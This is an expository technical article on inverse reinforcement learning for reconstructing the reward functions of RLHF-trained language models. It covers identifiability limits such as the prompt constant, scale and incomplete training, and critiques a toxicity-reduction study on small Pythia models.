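# Reconstructing the reward functions of RLHF-trained language models with inverse reinforcement learning

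## What is recovered, and from what evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a rule that scores actions or outcomes, from behaviour that presumably pursues it. Earlier uses were mostly in robotics and in models of how people drive or choose. Since October 2024, several groups have applied IRL to large language models, particularly those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. RLHF trains a model to score highly on a reward function that outsiders seldom see. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes this opacity as a key limitation of RLHF. Studies of reward recovery hope to infer the function from the model's replies.

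### How RLHF shapes a model

RLHF starts from a base model that has learned to continue text. Developers have often already fine-tuned it on demonstrations of good replies. Given the prompt "My neighbour's dog barks all night. Write him a note.", the model writes several notes. One threatens the neighbour, and another describes the problem and proposes a talk. A human annotator reads both and picks the second. Annotators repeat this for many prompts.

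A separate network, the reward model, then learns to score replies so that the ones people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is $\sigma(R(A)-R(B))$, with $R$ the reward model's score and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Under this model, a reply that scores two points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred.

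In the last step the model writes notes, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, PPO) adjusts the weights to raise

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi(\cdot|p)}[R(o)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|p)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot|p)\big),$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $o$ a reply and $\pi$ the model in training. The second term is the KL penalty. It charges the model for drifting from the base model, and $\beta$ sets the price. If the model has become eight times as likely as the base model to write a certain note, that note costs $\beta\ln 8$, about 0.2 points at $\beta=0.1$. Without the charge, the model could run off to whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. What comes out at the end is the aligned model.

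Studies of reward recovery often don't use human annotators. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead used a toxicity classifier, setting each reply's reward to minus its toxicity score. They had the model write continuations of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for prompts from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection, and trained it using PPO with a KL penalty against a frozen reference model.

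### The same problem backwards

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) takes its definition of IRL from Stuart Russell, who stated the problem in 1998 as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. For a language model, the behaviour is the replies and the inputs are the prompts. The environment is almost trivial, since each token the model emits is just added to the text.

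Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal. The set is large, and it always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that reward. An IRL method therefore needs a further principle for choosing among the rewards that fit, and work on language models has borrowed three such principles from the older IRL literature.

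Ng and Russell suggested preferring the reward that best separates the observed policy from inferior ones. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) builds a maximum-margin procedure on this suggestion. It describes each state by features (for a car, whether it has just hit something, or whether it is in the middle lane) and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these. The procedure starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights, within a fixed overall size, under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin. It then trains a policy that is optimal for those weights and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until no choice of weights gives the expert more than a tiny lead. By then some mixture of the collected policies has nearly the same average features as the expert, and therefore does nearly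 as well under the true reward, whatever the true weights are.

That guarantee covers performance only. Abbeel and Ng write that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly", which is harmless for making a car drive well but much less so for finding out what somebody rewarded. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applies the margin idea to language models. The recovered reward must score the aligned model's reply higher than the base model's reply to the same prompt.

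Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, drops the idea that the agent always does the best thing. It assumes that the probability of a whole path $\zeta$ through the environment is

$$P(\zeta)=\frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one more point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Among all distributions that match the agent's average features, this is the one that adds no further preferences of its own. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips that they had held back, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one, against 75% for a maximum-margin method and 72% for a model that simply predicted the fastest route. A reward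 as crude as travel time thus reproduced most of the behaviour, which is a reason not to read too much into good predictions alone. *IR$^3$* (2026) applies the exponential assumption to RLHF, with the base model's probabilities as the starting point that the reward then reweights.

Ramachandran and Amir infer a probability distribution over reward functions. Their Bayesian method starts with a prior, which gives each reward function a probability before any evidence, and updates it with each action the expert takes. The likelihood of an action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ represents how much the investigator trusts the expert to choose well. In their four-state example, a high reward at any one of three states would explain the expert's behavior,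 so the posterior spreads over all three explanations, while a method that returns a single reward would have to pick one.

Their paper also shows that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns exactly the most probable reward given a Laplacian prior, under which most states probably have almost no reward. The preference for a wide margin is therefore also an assumption about rewards, though a less explicit one. Bou and colleagues use the Bayesian approach for language models.

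### Tokens or whole replies

The investigator first has to decide what counts as one action. Joselowitz and colleagues treat each token as an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Bou and colleagues treat the whole reply as a single action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one step. They see no need for assumptions about long horizons when the model writes only one short reply. The two set-ups differ less in practice, because the reward that Joselowitz and colleagues fit is also a single number for a finished output.

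The reward inferred from the same replies can depend on whether the model is assumed to choose among whole replies or one step at a time. Ziebart and colleagues give an example of three equally good routes between two points, where two of the routes begin with the same stretch of road. A text equivalent might be three equally good replies, two of which open with "Sorry". If the model chooses among whole replies, each has a probability of one third. If it chooses each step by the best outcome still within reach, as in Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, each opening has a probability of one half, so the reply without "Sorry" gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. An investigator who assumed the exponential rule for whole replies would wrongly infer from those frequencies that the reply without "Sorry" has $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 points, more reward than either of the others. The whole-reply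 assumption suits RLHF that rewards finished replies, at least where training has come close to its optimum.

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses IRL to extract rewards from fixed sets of example texts. Its purpose is to fine-tune models better, rather than to reconstruct the reward of an aligned model.

### Which reward

"The model's reward" can mean at least three things: the training reward (the function that assigned scores during RLHF), the human preferences that this function stood for, or what the model came to pursue as a result, if it can be said to pursue anything.

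In the barking dog example, the annotators may have wanted notes that keep the peace between neighbours. The reward model may have learned that annotators tend to prefer notes with "please" and "kind regards", and the aligned model may have ended up apologising in every note. A recovered reward that favours "please" would then match the training reward closely but poorly describe what the annotators cared about, and it might not explain the apologies at all.

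The literature is imprecise about what is recovered. Joselowitz and colleagues speak of accuracy in predicting human preferences, but they test whether the recovered reward classifies sentences as toxic or non-toxic in agreement with the labels. Bou and colleagues want auditors to verify "what LLMs are truly trying to achieve". Their checks compare the recovered reward with the classifier that supplied the training reward and with the replies that resulted from training, but a model can score well on a reward without having adopted it as a goal.

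### What the investigator can see

Someone who uses a commercial model through a chat window sees only its replies and has to infer the reward from which ones appear and how often. With output probabilities, the investigator can also measure how likely the model is to write any given text, including text it would almost never produce, and compare that probability with the base model's. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is the log-ratio reward, on which the most direct recovery methods rely. Access to the weights adds the model's internal representations and the possibility of training it further. Checkpoints, copies that developers save during training, would also show the order in which the behaviour changed.

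Joselowitz and colleagues say that any recovery method needs outputs from the aligned model and features rich enough to separate desirable from undesirable behaviour. Their own method seems to need more, since it also uses replies from the base model and takes its features from that model's hidden states. Another network could perhaps supply the features, but the base model's replies are harder to replace, and they are unavailable when a developer releases only the finished assistant. For closed models, Joselowitz and colleagues advise choosing prompts that bring out the property of interest, such as factuality. Choosing such prompts requires the investigator to already have a fair idea of what the reward was about.

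Most of the studies train their own aligned model so that the true reward is known. Joselowitz and colleagues train a toxicity reward, run RLHF with it, apply IRL to the resulting model as if the reward were unknown, and compare the recovered reward with the original. They expected their small models to overfit, but accepted this in order to run a controlled test of whether the reward is recoverable. Such a test is useful because, with a commercial model, nobody outside the company could tell a correct recovery from a plausible wrong one. However, the known rewards tend to be simple. A toxicity classifier measures roughly one thing, so recovering it is only limited evidence that IRL can recover a reward that blends many annotators' judgements of helpfulness, honesty and tone.

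### Yardsticks

These measures recur in the studies:

- Rank correlation, usually Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs of texts that two rewards put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders; without ties, a tau of 0.4 means agreement on 70% of pairs.
- Pairwise accuracy is the share of reply pairs that the recovered reward puts in the right order, with 50% as chance.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the texts flagged as toxic are toxic) and recall (how many of the toxic texts get a flag), and it depends on where the investigator sets the cut-off.
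- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn acceptable text scores above a randomly drawn toxic one, with no cut-off needed.
- Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, so that a well-calibrated reward is right on about 80% of the pairs to which it gives 80%.
- The retraining test trains the base model on the recovered reward and compares the result with the aligned model.

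Pairwise accuracy depends on which reply in each pair counts as correct, and the definition varies. Bou and colleagues count the aligned model's reply as correct, even if it is the more toxic of the two. A recovered reward could therefore score well on their pairs by detecting which model wrote each reply, for instance from its style, without capturing anything about toxicity.

Doubling every score leaves rank correlation, pairwise accuracy and AUROC unchanged. It does affect retraining, because RLHF weighs reward against the KL penalty, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The retraining test is therefore more demanding in this respect, but as Abbeel and Ng caution, a policy can match the expert's performance even when it was trained on the wrong reward.

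## What a comparison with the base model can and cannot determine

An investigator who has the output probabilities of both models can compute the log-ratio reward of any reply. How closely that number follows the training reward depends on the policy RLHF produces, and the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective has an exact formula.

### The optimum and its inverse

Take a single prompt $p$ and write the objective as a sum over all possible replies:

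$$J(\pi)=\sum_o \pi(o|p)\left[R(p,o)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(o|p)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(o|p)}\right].$$

Since $R$ equals $\beta\ln e^{R/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the base probability. The products $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{R/\beta}$ do not generally add up to one. Call their total $Z(p)$. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(o|p)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(o|p)\,e^{R(p,o)/\beta}}{Z(p)},$$

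and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z(p)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the only best policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and $e^{R/\beta}$ as the evidence. They also point out that without the penalty the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring reply. An investigator would then learn only which reply scored highest.

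With the penalty, every reply keeps a trace of its reward. Solving for $R$ gives

$$R(p,o)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(o|p)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(o|p)}+\beta\ln Z(p).$$

The first term is $\beta$ times the log-ratio reward. The second term is the same for every reply to the prompt. The investigator cannot compute it because $Z(p)$ depends on the unknown rewards.

Suppose that the base model only ever writes three notes to the neighbour with the barking dog, and that $\beta=1$:

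| Note | Base probability | Training reward | Base × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | Aligned probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.03 |
| Complaint | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.03 |
| Proposal to talk | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.97 |

The products add up to 2.793, whose logarithm is 1.03, so every log-ratio is 1.03 below the true reward. The differences are still correct, with the complaint one point above the threat and the proposal one point above the complaint. But we can't tell from the last column whether the threat scored 0 or 10.

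### The prompt constant

Adding 10 to all three rewards multiplies all three products by $e^{10}$, and this factor cancels in the division by $Z(p)$, so the aligned model stays the same. The same is true of any prompt constant, which is an amount added to the reward of every reply to one prompt. It cancels at every value of $\beta$, so neither knowing $\beta$ nor seeing a second run with a different $\beta$ reveals it. More replies do not help either, since even exact probabilities do not determine the constant.

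If a second prompt has the same base probabilities but its three replies earned training rewards of 10, 11 and 12, their log-ratios are again −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. The worst reply to the second prompt therefore has a log-ratio 2 lower than that of the best reply to the first, although its training reward is 8 higher.

This affects how to test a recovered reward. Suppose harmless texts have a reward of 2 and toxic ones 0, and the base model gives only harmless replies to a friendly prompt and only toxic replies to a provocative one. All replies to the same prompt then have equal reward, so RLHF changes nothing and every log-ratio is zero. A test that pools the texts and looks for one threshold to separate them would give an AUROC of 50%, which is chance, even though the recovered reward is correct in every respect that the evidence can determine. A good F1 or AUROC on pooled texts must therefore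 depend partly on an assumption that makes rewards comparable across prompts, or on a lucky choice of prompts. Pairwise accuracy needs no such assumption if both replies in each pair answer the same prompt.

The simplest assumption of this kind is that the reward ignores the prompt, as a toxicity classifier does when it reads only the reply. The same note must then have the same reward after any prompt. Suppose the base model gives the same three notes in response to another prompt, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With the rewards in the table, the log-ratios for that prompt are −1.55, −0.55 and 0.45, each 0.52 lower than before. If the reward ignores the prompt, this difference can only come from the prompt constants, and the investigator can correct for it. One note that can follow both prompts is enough to determine the difference between their constants. If a chain of such overlaps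 connects all the prompts, only one unknown constant remains for the whole data set. In practice, two prompts seldom produce the same long reply word for word, so the investigator has to rely on a network that gives similar texts similar rewards, which is a looser version of the same assumption.

For rewards learned from human comparisons, losing the prompt constant may matter little. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt, so the constant a reward model adds for each prompt is an arbitrary result of training. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that if people also compare courses of action that begin from different starting states, the comparisons determine total rewards up to a single constant shared by all starting states. For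 RLHF, this would mean asking annotators to compare replies to different prompts, such as a note about a dog and an answer about tax law.

### Scale

The optimum depends only on $R/\beta$, so rewards of 0, 2 and 4 with $\beta=2$ lead to the same aligned model as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with $\beta=1$. If the developer has published $\beta$, the investigator can multiply the log-ratios by it. Otherwise the recovered reward is in units of $\beta$. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes $\beta$ in its formula for the aligned model but omits it when inverting the formula, which amounts to using these units. Training on a log-ratio reward reproduces the aligned model only if the KL penalty has strength 1, whatever strength the developer used.

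A second run on the same reward would reveal the ratio of the two penalties, but the investigator would still need to know one of them to determine the reward's scale.

The choice of $\beta$ affects how much an investigator can learn about the reward from a limited number of replies. At $\beta=20$ the aligned model writes the three notes with probabilities 0.482, 0.304 and 0.213. The exact opposite reward would give 0.517, 0.295 and 0.187, and the investigator could hardly tell the two apart from a few hundred replies. At $\beta=0.1$ the model proposes a talk nearly every time, complains in roughly one of 15,000 replies and threatens in roughly one of 190 million. The investigator can then tell which note has the highest reward, but little else. An intermediate value would be the most informative, but developers choose $\beta$ for other reasons.

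### Training that stops short

The inversion assumes that RLHF reached its optimum. Suppose instead that training stops when the model answers half the time like the base model and half the time like the optimal policy. The probabilities are then 0.340, 0.296 and 0.365, and the log-ratios are −0.39, −0.01 and 0.60. The gaps between successive log-ratios are about 0.37 and 0.61, whereas both gaps in the training reward were 1.

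Any such mixture preserves the order of the rewards. If a share $w$ of the replies comes from the optimal policy, the ratio of each reply's probability to its probability under the base model is $1-w$ plus $w$ times the ratio at the optimum, so a reply with more reward still has a higher ratio. But the log-ratios no longer show how far apart the rewards are. Someone who took them at face value would wrongly conclude that moving from complaint to proposal is worth much more than moving from threat to complaint. This happens even though the mixture achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement in the KL-penalised objective, which is 0.70 for the base model, 0.94 for the mixture and 1.03 at the optimum.

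Stopping training before it reaches the optimum can also be harmless. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal policies for all strengths of the KL constraint form one family, in which the base model's probabilities are multiplied by $e^{\alpha R}$ and $\alpha$ grows as the constraint loosens. If training happens to move along this family, an unfinished run looks like a finished one with a larger $\beta$, and the recovered reward is wrong only in scale.

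Actual training is probably messier. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) works out the highest reward attainable for a given KL divergence from the base model and compares real training runs with that limit on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to the limit. PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that compares each reply with others to the same prompt, stayed well below it.

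A model below the limit has moved away from the base model in ways that the reward does not fully account for, but the log-ratio counts all movement as reward. If training happened to double the probability of one note and leave that of an equally good note unchanged, their log-ratios would differ by $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 points. The log-ratio would then show a preference between two notes that are tied, so it can get the order wrong too, and the even mixture is a fairly mild example.

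Yang and colleagues also prove that a model that respects the KL limit and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable reward is within a KL divergence of $\alpha\varepsilon$ of the optimal policy. This bound constrains the log-ratios of common replies much more tightly than those of rare ones. Suppose the optimal policy would write a particular note once in 1,000 replies and the real model writes it once in 10,000. This difference may add less than 0.001 to the divergence, but it shifts the note's log-ratio by 2.3.

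An investigator cannot tell from the two models alone whether training was incomplete. For any aligned model, however it was produced, we can define a reward as $\beta$ times the log-ratio of its probabilities to the base model's. Then $Z(p)=1$, and the model is exactly optimal for that reward. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the training reward looked like this, or even that there was one.

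A second run at another $\beta$ would partly check whether training had finished. If both runs finished, every log-ratio gap in one is the same multiple of the corresponding gap in the other. If the developer had also trained the note-writer with $\beta=2$ and again stopped at an even mixture, the gaps would be 0.23 and 0.29. The first gap would have shrunk by a factor of 1.64 and the second by a factor of 2.12, and these unequal factors would show that at least one run had not finished. Outsiders rarely get to see two such runs, though.

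### Replies that hardly ever occur

A fourth possible note, an apology in verse on behalf of the dog, has a reward of 5, by far the highest, but the base model writes it only once in a million replies. The aligned model then writes it about once in 19,000 replies. An investigator who draws 1,000 replies from each model will most likely never see it. The same would be true if its reward were −5, so the samples probably won't reveal that this note has the highest reward.

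Output probabilities help in principle, since the log-ratio would be 3.97 in one case and −6.03 in the other. But this again assumes that training reached its optimum, this time for a note the model may never have written during training. A note it never wrote received no score, so its probability changed only as a side effect of what the model learned from other notes. The log-ratio then measures how the training generalised rather than the training reward. And where the base probability is exactly zero, as happens when sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, the aligned probability at the optimum is zero whatever the reward.

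If a reply is common in the base model but never appears in samples from the aligned model, the investigator knows that its reward is low relative to the alternatives but not how low. For example, the base model writes the threat half the time. If the threat does not appear in 1,000 aligned replies, its aligned probability is probably below 0.003 and its log-ratio below about −5.

More data reduces this kind of uncertainty, but not uncertainty about the prompt constant. For a note as rare as the verse, this takes tens of thousands of replies per prompt.

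### Longer sequences of choices

The three notes are a problem with a single step. The general theory deals with agents that pass through many states, and there the prompt constant turns out to be a special case of potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ without changing which policies are optimal. Here $\Phi$, the potential, is any function of the state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant, no other change is safe in every environment.

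If rewards are not discounted, these additions cancel over the tokens of a reply, except for the potentials at the prompt and at the end. If the potential at the end is set to zero, the reply's total reward falls by $\Phi$ of the prompt, which is the prompt constant. The comparison does not determine how the total is divided among the tokens. Token rewards of 0 and 2 for a two-token reply would train the same model as token rewards of 5 and −3.

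Token log-ratios are one way of dividing a note's total log-ratio among its tokens. Suppose that the threat and the complaint both begin with "Your" and the proposal with "Hello". The base model opens with "Your" 80% of the time and the aligned model 47% of the time, which gives the word a log-ratio of −0.53. The training reward scored only finished notes, not individual words, and the log-ratio is negative because notes that begin with "Your" tend to score poorly. The remaining tokens add −0.50 for the threat and 0.50 for the complaint, for totals of −1.03 and −0.03. An auditor who looked at each token's log-ratio might wrongly conclude that the reward penalised the word "Your".

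Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains undetermined about the reward function when an agent earns a bonus of $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, which rewards it for varying them. Their result also applies to the KL penalty, which is such a bonus combined with an extra reward of $\beta\ln\pi_{\text{base}}$. They assume that the investigator knows the policy, $\lambda$, the discount factor and the workings of the environment exactly. The value of a state is the total that the agent expects from there on. Even with all this knowledge, the investigator can assign any value to each state, and exactly one reward function will fit, so the ambiguity is one free number per state. This is because a state with $k$ actions has $k$ unknown rewards but only $k-1$ independent probabilities, since the probabilities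 must add up to one. The note-writer had three rewards and two independent probabilities.

Cao and colleagues also prove that an investigator can determine the reward up to a single constant by observing two agents that share it but have different discount rates or act in environments that work differently enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments do not differ enough to identify the reward if shaping it with one potential in the first and another in the second can produce the same function.

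Prompts fail this test because text only grows, so the model leaves the bare prompt with its first token and never returns to it. A potential of 1 at the prompt and 0 everywhere else lowers the reward of the first step by 1 and changes nothing afterwards. This is true in both environments, whatever happens later and whatever the discount rate. Cao and colleagues make the same observation about any state that an agent never revisits. Changing the environment after the prompt therefore cannot remove the prompt constant. To remove it, the model would have to choose between prompts, for instance by picking which of two questions to answer.

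Skalse and colleagues add the problem of coverage. They find that even unlimited observations of an agent that follows one of the two exponential choice rules common in IRL cannot rule out potential shaping, or any change to the reward of steps that the agent can never reach. Where the next state is partly random, the observations also cannot rule out changes that preserve the average reward of each action. Appending a token involves no such randomness, so this extra ambiguity disappears for plain text, but it would return for a model that calls tools with unpredictable results.

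According to Skalse and colleagues, whether ambiguity is a problem depends on how the reward will be used. Someone can retrain the base model on the same prompts just as well without knowing the prompt constants, but not knowing them makes it much harder to flag toxic texts with a single threshold. These results assume that the agent follows the supposed rule, which they concede human demonstrators rarely do.

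### Whether a recovered reward transfers

The usual argument for recovering a reward rather than copying the behaviour is that a reward can be reused in new circumstances. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) call a recovered reward $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of environments if its optimal policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ under the true reward in each of them. The more favourable theorem of Cao and colleagues requires exact knowledge of both policies. With a finite number of demonstrations, the recovered reward fits only approximately, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case in which an approximate fit is far from sufficient for transfer.

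Their example has two states, with a true reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other. The agent's actions have no influence on its next state in the first environment and almost none in the second. The expert therefore acts nearly at random in both, and the reverse of the true reward explains its behaviour almost perfectly. Yet the two environments pass the rank condition, an algebraic test for whether perfect data would determine the reward up to a constant. In a third environment, where actions do affect the next state, a policy trained on the reversed reward goes to the wrong state and loses about 4.81 under the true reward, which is at most 1 per step. Similarly, the reward has barely influenced the note-writer's replies at $\beta=20$, so a reward that fits them well may still be wrong.

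Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles, which measure how different two environments are. If two experts act in sufficiently different environments, a recovered reward that fits both closely enough transfers to any environment. With a single expert, their results guarantee transfer only to environments close to the original one. The theorems assume a finite set of states, all of which the agent visits, and experts who maximize reward plus a bonus for varied choices.

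For language models, the nearest thing to a new environment is a different base model or a new set of prompts. With a different base model and the same prompts, the prompt constants cancel again and the measured gaps can carry over. But the new model may often write replies that the old one never wrote. If it produces the verse apology 30% of the time, retraining will depend heavily on a reward that nobody has measured. New prompts are harder still. Skalse and colleagues note that when the reachable states differ a lot, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to fill in missing information in one way rather than another.

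The investigator can partly control which gaps remain. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the investigator knows how strongly the expert favours better actions, the counterpart of knowing $\beta$. An environment is informative about a feature's weight to the extent that changing the weight would change the expert's behaviour there. If behaviour would not change at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal the weight. The method first tries every environment in turn, then repeatedly chooses the one that can add the most information. In the paper's experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to reach an equally transferable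 reward.

In the one-step case, this information is proportional to how much a feature varies among the aligned model's replies to a prompt. If the replies to a prompt are always polite, sampling more of them reveals nothing further about the reward penalty for rudeness. A feature that varies only between prompts, such as the topic, is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so its effect on the reward is part of the prompt constant and can't be recovered. An investigator interested in rudeness should therefore look for prompts where the aligned model is still sometimes rude, rather than sample more replies to prompts where it never is.

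## Toxicity reduction in two small Pythia models

In October 2024, Joselowitz and colleagues posted a study that applied IRL to language models they had trained to write less toxic text. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this on a model already trained with RLHF. A revised version appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025. The models have 70 million and 410 million parameters, which is very small for language models, and belong to Pythia, a family made for interpretability research. The method does not use the models' output probabilities.

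### A toy task with adjectives

Joselowitz and colleagues first fine-tuned the 70M model on 500 sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}", half with a toxic adjective and half with a harmless one, so that it would produce both kinds. They then ran RLHF with a reward of about 0.5 for a non-toxic adjective from their list, −0.5 for a toxic one, −0.3 if both appeared and 0 if neither did. Random noise of up to 0.2 either way kept the model from settling on a single word.

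The training worked almost perfectly. These are the adjectives in 500 outputs from each model:

| Adjective | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| On the toxic list | 151 | 0 |
| On the non-toxic list | 217 | 499 |
| On neither list, mostly made-up words | 132 | 1 |

To recover the reward, they paired non-toxic outputs of the aligned model with toxic outputs of the base model and fitted a function that scores the non-toxic outputs higher. They tested it on the original 500 sentences and report a precision of 0.73, a recall of 0.92 and a Kendall's tau of 0.40. The unrounded precision and recall imply that the function correctly classified 229 of the 250 sentences in one class and misclassified 83 of the 250 in the other, for an accuracy of 79%. It is unclear which class is which, because the paper attributes the high recall to good detection of toxic outputs in one place and of non-toxic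 outputs in another.

The tau of 0.40 may be close to the best possible. The order of two sentences in the same class depends only on random noise in the training reward, and half of all pairs are within a class. If the test used those noisy rewards, perfectly separating the classes would give a tau of only about 0.5. A tau of 0.40 would then mean that the function correctly ordered about 90% of the pairs with one toxic and one non-toxic sentence.

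Joselowitz and colleagues also varied the mix of examples. Adding toxic sentences to a fixed set of non-toxic ones raised precision to 0.77 at best, while adding non-toxic sentences to a fixed set of toxic ones lowered both precision and tau. They conclude that a few informative negative examples may be more useful than many similar positive ones. They also report a precision of 0.64 with no toxic examples, which is strange for a method that learns from pairs, and they do not explain what they compared the non-toxic sentences with.

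### Training the aligned models

The base models for the main experiments were the two Pythia models after one round of fine-tuning on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations. The training reward was the negative of a toxicity classifier's score. The larger aligned model seems to be available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where jaredjoss uploaded it as *pythia-410m-roberta-lr_8e7-kl_01-steps_12000-rlhf-model*. The model's name suggests that the classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a network that researchers often use to classify text.

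The two PPO runs differed in training settings as well as model size. The 70M model had a KL coefficient of 0.035 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, and trained for 600 steps with 16 texts per step. The 410M model had a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷, and trained for 12,000 steps with two texts per step. The stronger KL penalty and lower learning rate would both tend to keep the larger model near its starting point.

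The texts came from the Jigsaw collection of online comments with toxicity labels. Joselowitz and colleagues took 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic comments, fitted the recovered reward on 1,500 of them, and kept 250 of each kind for testing.

### The printed algorithm and the actual one

The paper gives a version of Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin algorithm, which alternates between finding a reward and training a policy on it. The note-writer from the earlier sections illustrates why the algorithm alternates. Suppose the investigator describes each note by two features, the number of insults and the number of times the word "please" appears. The aligned model averages 0.1 insults and 0.8 pleases per note, while the base model averages 0.6 and 0.3. If the squares of the two weights must sum to 1, weights of −0.71 per insult and +0.71 per please separate the models by the widest margin.

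The algorithm then trains a new model on this reward. The new model might write no insults and three pleases per note, for a score of 2.12, while the aligned model scores only 0.49. In that case, the weights don't explain why the aligned model behaves as it does. In the second round, the weights must score the aligned model above both rivals, and the widest margin now comes from −0.98 per insult and −0.22 per please. "Please" had a positive weight in the first round only because it became more common during RLHF.

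However, the algorithm has no term for the KL penalty. If the penalty kept the aligned model from writing "please" more often, the second set of weights wrongly represents that effect as a negative reward for the word.

Joselowitz and colleagues seem to have skipped these rounds in their main experiments. An appendix describes at most 60 iterations, each processing 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from the pool of 1,500. It doesn't mention training a new model on the current reward and sampling from it. Without that step, the method describes how two sets of text differ but can't determine which of those differences increased the original reward.

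What they fitted is a linear function of a text's hidden representation $h(o)$,

$$\hat R(o)=w^\top h(o)+b,$$

on top of a frozen network, so that training changed only $w$ and $b$. With $x=\hat R(o^+)-\hat R(o^-)$ for a non-toxic text $o^+$ and a toxic text $o^-$, the printed loss is $-x$ if $x$ is positive and $-2x$ if it is negative. A pair in which the non-toxic text is two points ahead has a loss of −2. If it is two points behind, the loss is 4.

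This loss has no margin, so it keeps falling as the gap widens. Once the total is below zero, doubling $w$ lowers it further, and the scores can keep growing until training ends. The printed algorithm prevents this by limiting the length of $w$ to 1. The training details describe another version, with a minimum margin and a penalty factor, both set to 5 for the 70M model and to 10 for the 410M model. That loss would presumably stop falling once the gap reached the minimum.

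All three versions would probably find similar directions for $w$. Under the printed loss, every pair moves $w$ towards the difference between its non-toxic and toxic representations, with twice the weight if the pair is in the wrong order. The result is close to an ordinary linear classifier. The versions differ in the size of the scores, and none of them determines the scores' overall level, because $b$ cancels out of every difference between scores.

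### Accuracy and the cut-off at zero

The paper gives two sets of figures for how well the recovered rewards classify the labelled test sentences:

| | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the main text | 84.15% | 88.52% |
| F1 in the main text | 82.36% | 86.19% |
| Non-toxic sentences classified correctly (appendix) | 99.2% | 74.0% |
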